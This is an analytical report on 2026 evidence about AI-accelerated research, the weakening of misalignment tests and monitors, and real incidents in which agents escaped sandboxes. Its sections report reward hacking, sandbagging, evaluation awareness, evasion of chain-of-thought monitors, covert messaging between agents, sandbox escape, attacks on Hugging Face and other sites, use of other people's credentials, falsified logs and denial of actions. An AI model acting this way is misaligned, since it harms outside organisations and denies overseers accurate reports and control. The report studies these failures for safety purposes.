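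Unreleased models made a large difference to METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR included three, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR said its own number was higher because its data included newer models. On thezvi's reading, someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that there was one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate.

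METR's best guess was that around 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Causes other than AI use had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they described signs that this might change soon.

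Staff estimated their own gains to be much higher. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, if AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would be only about 1.8 times as fast, because the work would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of the original time.

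An earlier estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa has the same problem. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. AI systems may well write longer code than people do for the same result, and even doubling researchers' output might not double the rate at which models improve, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

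In September 2026, while METR's study was under way, Anthropic said that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's factor of 1.9 is a different quantity because it includes every cause. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then AI raised the rate to about 1.7 times what it had been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), which is less than double. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with this. METR's data also ran until late October and included a model that Anthropic may not have finished training in September.

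But the agreement depends on using the middle of a wide interval. At the upper end, an acceleration of 2.8 times, the same calculation gives about 2.4 for AI alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for that policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood under the policy.

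The precise figure is doubtful. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

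Readers cannot settle these doubts for themselves and have to take METR's word for much of the study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing, and it matters for safety too, given how competition affects developers.

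METR's record with Anthropic gives some grounds for doing so. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic openly, which an evaluator eager to please the company would be unlikely to do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few respondents and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In November, according to NDTV, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration under way.

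If the estimate is roughly right, it affects the margin even if testing times have not changed. A twelve-week correction cycle now spans about as much progress as 23 weeks used to. To complete as many cycles for the same amount of progress as before, Anthropic would have to shorten each one to a little over six weeks. At the two ends of METR's interval, the cycle would have to be eight weeks or a little over four. AI may also be shortening correction cycles, since the tools that speed up capability research also help people write tests and read logs. METR's factor of 1.9 does not include that effect.

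METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### When the margin ends before release

The release dates above could all overstate the time available, because developers often deploy models internally before releasing them. METR's 2025 essay on this problem compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong precautions long before deployment. By the same reasoning, developers should forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and should not build one that their safeguards cannot handle.

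Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the point more strongly in a July 2026 post quoted by Axios: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expected a smart misaligned model to do harm before release, during training or its developer's internal tests.

That month's attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, because it happened during a test, before OpenAI had released all the models involved. Anyone measuring the margin up to the release date would have thought there was still time. The attack also counts against the view that more testing always lengthens the margin. A test of dangerous abilities has to let the model try to use them, so a badly contained test can itself be a consequential deployment. One attack that did limited damage shows that this can happen, but not that it will happen often.

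METR's study adds evidence about ordinary internal use. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and still had not released it on 5 November, at least 97 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models for their own research, and these models were behind much of the acceleration that METR measured. If employees began using a model within a week of the end of its training, the company had about a week to test it before internal deployment, however long customers then had to wait. The time available for testing before use therefore depends on the date of first internal use, which can't be determined from release dates.

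How much this shortens the margin depends on what the model is allowed to do inside the company. If a researcher reads an assistant's suggestions before using them, the researcher can catch mistakes, and according to METR this is still how AI contributes to most of the important work at Anthropic. An agent that can change training code or start experiments without approval is much closer to consequential deployment. A developer can also choose something in between, giving a new model to a small group first, restricting its access to the company's systems, and widening both as test results come in. This lengthens the margin without delaying the public release, though researchers lose some of the speed that made the model attractive to them.

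Making customers wait for a product doesn't slow the developer's research, but a company that believes its newest model nearly doubles the pace of its work loses something every day its researchers go without it. METR's estimate therefore gives developers a commercial reason to hurry internal deployment in particular, where outsiders are least able to see how long the tests took. Rivals may feel the model's effects in the developer's next release even if they don't know the model exists.

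For this reason, some evaluators want outside testing during training. They might then find a fault before employees or customers depended on the model, but they would be testing a model that was still changing, so a result from one checkpoint might not hold for the next. A separate difficulty is knowing what tests can still detect in a model that recognises them. Chan thought that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that none would solve the underlying problem, which is that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

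## Whether tests still reveal misalignment

More time for testing helps only if the tests can still detect misalignment. Most published evidence about misalignment comes from behavioural evaluations, in which testers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does.

### How a behavioural evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent respects warnings. The developer writes a scenario in which the agent has to free up space on a server and finds a note asking people not to delete a certain folder. Because the same model can act differently each time, the developer runs the scenario hundreds of times, usually with variations. A judge, often another AI model, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent ignored the note. The model's rate of misbehaviour on that test is the share of runs in which it ignored the note.

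OpenAI repeats fixed sets of tests like this on each new generation of models, according to its *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026. The tests check, for instance, whether agents get around explicit refusals of permission, mislead users about obstacles, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Anthropic's automated audit grades behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of an outside summary of that model's system card. If such a score is an average, it can hide rare but severe failures. A model that scores 10 in one conversation out of a hundred and 1 in the rest averages 1.09.

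Judges' mistakes matter more as misbehaviour becomes rarer. If a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, nearly all its flags are correct when the model misbehaves in 20% of runs. When the model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs, about seven flags in ten are false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss flags.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a pseudonymous researcher on LessWrong, describes almost dismissing real cheating as grading errors. On a benchmark that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of nearly zero in almost every environment. Peralice skimmed the few runs that the grader had flagged and thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had misstated numbers in its own code, and the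 real numbers made the solution do something different from what the model had described.

Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the judge. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI notes that a model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, refuse a task so that the behaviour of interest never appears, find the answers online, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, given a test of finding obscure information on the web, sometimes recognised the test and decoded its hidden answers.

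### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can appear in a model's written reasoning, for example as a remark that a situation looks artificial. Researchers can also look for it with interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal activity and so count something different from written remarks.

Anthropic's latest measure uses interpretability. An investigator reviews each conversation from the automated audit along with readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). OpenAI's researchers counted written remarks instead. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in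 a test of respecting warnings with similar situations in real use, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same outside summary as the audit score, gives an earlier Anthropic count of written remarks.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by way of cheema | Audit conversations in which awareness of a test shaped a choice, judging by internal activity | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.2: 43% |
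| Hsu and Arnesen, by way of Infobae | Runs in which the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation | Six models: 57.0–83.7% in the test, 4.6–23.5% in real use |
| Anthropic, by way of *Evaluation Awareness* | Written remarks about being tested, in the automated audit | Mythos Preview: about 30% more than Opus 4.6 |

These results don't show that OpenAI's models recognise tests more often than Anthropic's, because a passing remark about a test counts in the second row but not in the first. Even measurements of the same type can be hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied experiments in which models must tell records of tests from records of real use. The choice of model used to produce the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements and could change the ranking of the models. Prompts that brought out awareness well in one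 model did little better than chance on others.

A measured rise can also have a trivial cause. Anthropic attributed the 30% increase for Mythos Preview mostly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently, and only slightly to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

Still, within each company, newer models show more signs of recognizing tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Developers can't solve the problem by counting only the runs in which a model voices no suspicion, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of a test without saying so.

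### What models do when they recognise a test

A model's ability to recognise tests makes them less reliable only if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with test awareness in Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. An earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, had a similar result. Both experiments suggest that ordinary tests made these models look somewhat safer than they were.

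The effect may have grown since then. Peralice put models in a situation that invited cheating, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large would make test results a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

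Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite error. All six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many of the models seem to have misunderstood the test. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the testers wanted them to, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the testers wanted them to resist malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that made the second guess would presumably ignore the warning as a trick, and so fail the test while trying to behave well.

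Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation. Telling the model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may also help explain what happened with Fable 5.2, since peralice's line mentions agent behaviour, which hints at what the benchmark measures.

Developers can't correct a test score by a fixed amount for a model's awareness of being tested, because they don't know in advance whether that awareness makes the model look better or worse. The tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model will misbehave, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to deploy it.

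Cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 knew it was being tested while giving little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic had already reported an experiment measuring this effect in Opus 4.6. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

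The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI has models continue real, anonymised conversations while another model simulates the responses of any software they use. But inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that it's a test, and better models detect them more easily. A test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obvious to the next, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests to keep them equally effective. Still, OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had seen in a long-running model, and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

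### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers can partly make up for weak tests by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. If the model writes that it plans to ignore a warning, a monitor (usually another AI model) can catch the plan even when the final action looks innocent.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor the model compared with previous ones. OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers told the model to try. It had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It thought the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where a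 model has less reason to write its plan down.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But a model can misbehave less and still leave more misbehaviour undetected. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model commits 20 violations in a thousand runs and its monitor catches 90% of them, while its successor commits 10 but the monitor catches half. Alerts fall from 18 to 5, which looks like progress, but missed violations rise from 2 to 5.

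OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitors in some tests. Thezvi argues that monitoring written reasoning has lost its value where it matters or soon will, but accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The evidence so far shows what these models can do when told to evade a monitor, but gives much less indication of how often they would do so unprompted.

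### Why METR's estimates became unreliable

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. METR (2026) relied mainly on this argument when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it thinks limited ability does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models. This argument requires testers to show what a model cannot do.

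METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counted such attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

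Besides the cheating, METR had few long tasks to test models on. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A model with only a 50% chance on each of those would complete all five about once in 32 attempts, so five successes are decent evidence that it can usually do such work. But they don't show the upper limit of its abilities, which METR could find only with tasks that the model fails for lack of ability.

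METR still did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence is reasonable for a typical new model but would be much weaker for one that jumped above the trend, which is the case that is most important for a safety test to catch.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that in November METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. The model had nearly reached the maximum score on a long internal task, while its predecessors had solved between half and three-quarters of it. It also solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

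A weak score may also mean that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In its August report, Anthropic considered this possible, either because people had instructed the model to hold back or because the model had chosen to do so to get deployed or face less monitoring. As upper limits on ability become harder to establish, developers have to rely more on tests of behaviour, which have the problems described above.

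### What testers have caught

Developers and outside testers nevertheless found a good deal of misbehaviour in 2026, some of it before release. In its study of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR saw cheating directly in the model's work, so there was little doubt that it had happened. OpenAI also shared reports of internal incidents in which the model had tried to conceal its misbehaviour. In one type of incident, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence.

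METR took this as reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these fairly open faults, it would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which leaves the model less incentive to hide its intentions there. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Outsiders could not determine whether they had with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

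Together, METR's two statements make the evidence hard to interpret. If visible faults are reassuring and their absence is worrying, no result of this kind of test can show that a model is safe. METR's position is still sensible, because the absence of visible faults is worrying only while it is plausible that faults are being hidden. If testers could rule that out, a clean result would be reassuring.

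Automated auditors search for faults that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI gives auditing agents considerable computing power and lets them change a task, watch the model's response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, trying to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI does not name the models. It can verify such actions from its records, but nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed.

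The same limitation applies to Anthropic's automated audit and to Petri, the auditing tool that Rinehart credits with much of the progress on alignment. Anthropic has used Petri to compare models. The company also called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, where it scored better than Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 on a variety of measures. These scores reflect only how often an auditor provoked bad behaviour.

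Researchers can measure what an auditor misses only if they already know the answer, for example because they planted the fault themselves. Bowman proposed tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on something similar, the company's experience with adversarially designed training, in arguing that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. That experience is one of four lines of evidence and supports only "somewhat unlikely", while the assessment of the finished models supports "unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four. But evaluation awareness could weaken more than one of them, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models, another of the four, also comes partly from similar tests.

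Interpretability is the most promising way to detect misalignment that a model hides during tests, since it doesn't rely on the model's visible behavior. According to *Section 4a* of the outside summary, Anthropic regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while Mythos Preview was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. Anthropic's researchers likewise concluded that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless or destructive actions broke the rules.

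In these cases the researchers already knew that the model had misbehaved, and used interpretability to find out why. The labels they gave to the internal signals are harder to verify. Anthropic could check its finding that Sonnet 5's internal activity distinguished tests from real use, because people know which conversations are tests. In the experiment on Opus 4.6, suppressing the signals changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, which is another kind of check.

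Finding a harmful aim in a model that shows no bad behaviour is harder. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, but nobody knows independently whether it had any. So although interpretability has done well at explaining faults that people could already see, it is much less proven at finding hidden ones.

### Better tests or worse models

When testers report more faults, either the models have become worse or the testers have become better at finding them. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The higher estimate therefore reflects what Anthropic had learned, and doesn't show that its models had become more dangerous.

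Rates from different tests can't settle the question. Peralice found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs, while the testing company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for the same model in its own 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Had the first test been used one year and the second the next, the rate would have appeared to fall about sevenfold even though the model hadn't changed.

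Testers have to run the same test on old and new models to separate the two explanations. Anthropic did this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

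Since the test was the same, the models must have changed. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Better behaviour seems to explain most of the fall. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the sandbox rate dropped from 21% to 3.3%, while Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness rose only from 35% to 36%. Awareness rose much more between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the sandbox rate changed by only about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic measured awareness in different conversations, and a model can become more responsive to tests without recognising them more often.

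Measurements from real use would provide a firmer check, because a model's skill at recognising tests matters much less there. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them, and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2%. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted all the tests it was supposed to update, although it had deleted one. But this is a single measurement, and showing a trend would require repeating it with newer agents on similar work.

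No published series of results yet compares successive models on both a fixed test and matching cases from real use. Hsu and Arnesen come closest, but they match test cases to real ones only approximately, and they cover six models and one kind of behaviour. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. If OpenAI keeps the cases the same and publishes the results for each new model, outsiders will have a much better chance of telling a repaired model from one that has learned to recognise the test.

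## How long misbehaviour went unnoticed in 2026

When a test misses a fault, the developer's next chance to correct it comes when someone sees the system misbehave. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered or probed outsiders' computer systems, mostly during training or testing. The dates of these incidents show how long detection can take. They also show that a developer can see misbehaviour without understanding what it means, and can know about it for weeks before telling anyone else.

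### The recorded incidents

The table lists the main incidents in rough order of occurrence. Cells are blank where the date or the observer is unknown.

| Incident | Behaviour occurred | Developer found it | Who noticed first | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three breaches during evaluations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 30 July |
| OpenAI: attack on RubyGems | 11 May | | RubyGems, which took it for spam | 11 September |
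| OpenAI: probing of Hugging Face | From 13 May | | | Partly on 26 August, more in September |
| OpenAI: takeover of a German wiki | From May | June, outside researchers suspect | | 4 September |
| Google: incident in a Gemini test | May | | | September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
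| Anthropic: fourth breach | | | | 9 September |
| OpenAI: escape during a training run | 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | OpenAI | By 25 September |
| Gemini agents run by Trajectory Labs: probing of Epoch AI | 20 October | | Epoch AI | 16 November |

RubyGems, which distributes software packages, noticed the agents' activity but did not identify its source. According to CNA's *OpenAI's software targeted another site before Hugging Face*, the site saw a spam campaign and temporarily suspended new accounts. In September it still could not say whether AI agents were responsible. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that outside researchers had made the connection to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the connection but said the agents had used the site for benign tasks. The researchers believe the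 agents also tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems could protect its own site but could not correct the agents, and it didn't know which company to warn.

The public may have learned of the wiki case much later than OpenAI did. Agents posted more than 18,000 messages on the site, including advice on cheating at tasks and evading detection, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). Researchers suspect that OpenAI found out in June, because the site had visitors from internet addresses linked to the company that month and posting then fell sharply. OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment already described in its safety reports. It conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for when to disclose such incidents.

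The October case involving Epoch AI comes from a secondhand account, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). An outside company was running the agents, so it is also unclear whose delay in detection the case shows.

Some later cases come from ordinary use of a product. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, relaying Reuters, describes a Meta employee who found out that the company's Muse agent had read private messages only because it sent a reminder to answer one. Meta called such cases isolated. NewCore, a security company, counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to get into NewCore employees' accounts. None succeeded, but NewCore said that the bot denied what it had done. A user who relied on the bot's own account would have missed the attempts, and Muse's reading of the messages might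 also have gone unnoticed if it hadn't sent the reminder.

### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began with ExploitGym, a set of exercises OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. The task was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, because the specified flaw did not provide a way in.

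OpenAI ran the exercises without some of the safeguards it uses on released models, to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August that agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board.

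OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this three times before the attack began on 11 July:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to unusual network activity by ExploitGym agents | Let the exercises continue | 14 |
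| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the internal service | Rebuilt the service, then resumed the exercises on 7 July | 6 |

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The agents were there to practise hacking, so signs of hacking probably looked less alarming than they would have elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

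By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. Two days later Hugging Face cut off their access, and on 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

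On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies discovered they had been looking at the same agents. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different version. It says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two versions may not differ much, because OpenAI's alert concerned intruders in its own systems, and the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect them to the attack. In either version, the attack had been over for six days when the alert came, so OpenAI's monitoring played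 no part in ending it.

OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the attack nine days after it began. But people who could have stopped the exercises had seen related misbehaviour on 27 June. Most of the time lost before the attack was therefore lost in the next part of the correction cycle, finding out what a fault means and what causes it. A faster alarm would have helped only if the people who received it had also judged the misbehaviour differently.

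### What METR concluded about motive

Late in July OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs and a copy of the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

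Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had realised their task was impossible and were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them and reject any obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues about this check in other records stored at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

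This is reward hacking by a large group of agents working together. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Hugging Face's investigators had inferred a slightly different motive, that the agents wanted the exercises' solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions. METR's conclusion about motive is more convincing because Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

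This conclusion is preliminary. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model. The records were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how OpenAI responded to the incident.

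The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records, all of them obvious small-scale trials. The false entries they saw were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But human investigators depend on the same kind of record, so an agent that could falsify it convincingly might go undetected for much longer.

The agents in this attack wrote openly about their plans. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the system would have had to find, but the agents' openness makes it plausible.

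### Evidence that nobody had read

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three breaches, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

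Anthropic had therefore had the evidence for about three months, and it found the evidence within two days of starting to look. Only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed were involved, so a spot check of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic says that monitoring the evaluations as they ran, or reviewing the records more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

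Anthropic regards these breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A misunderstanding with an outside partner left the agents with internet access after they had been told they had none, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. This explanation fits some of the three cases better than others. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but persuaded itself it was still in a simulation, while an unreleased research model stopped once it understood. Anthropic sees some sign of progress in this sequence, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

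The review also shows how late disclosure by one company can delay detection at others. Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI did know about the wiki in June and had said so then, Anthropic might have started weeks earlier.

### Compared with the pace of new models

Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index held it for a median of seven weeks. If detection takes longer than that, a stronger model has usually appeared before anyone finds the fault. The next table gives the delays in weeks from the first known misbehaviour, with a range where only the month is known.

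| Incident | Weeks until the developer found it | Weeks until disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 12–16 | 13–17 |
| RubyGems | | 18 |
| German wiki | | 14–18 |
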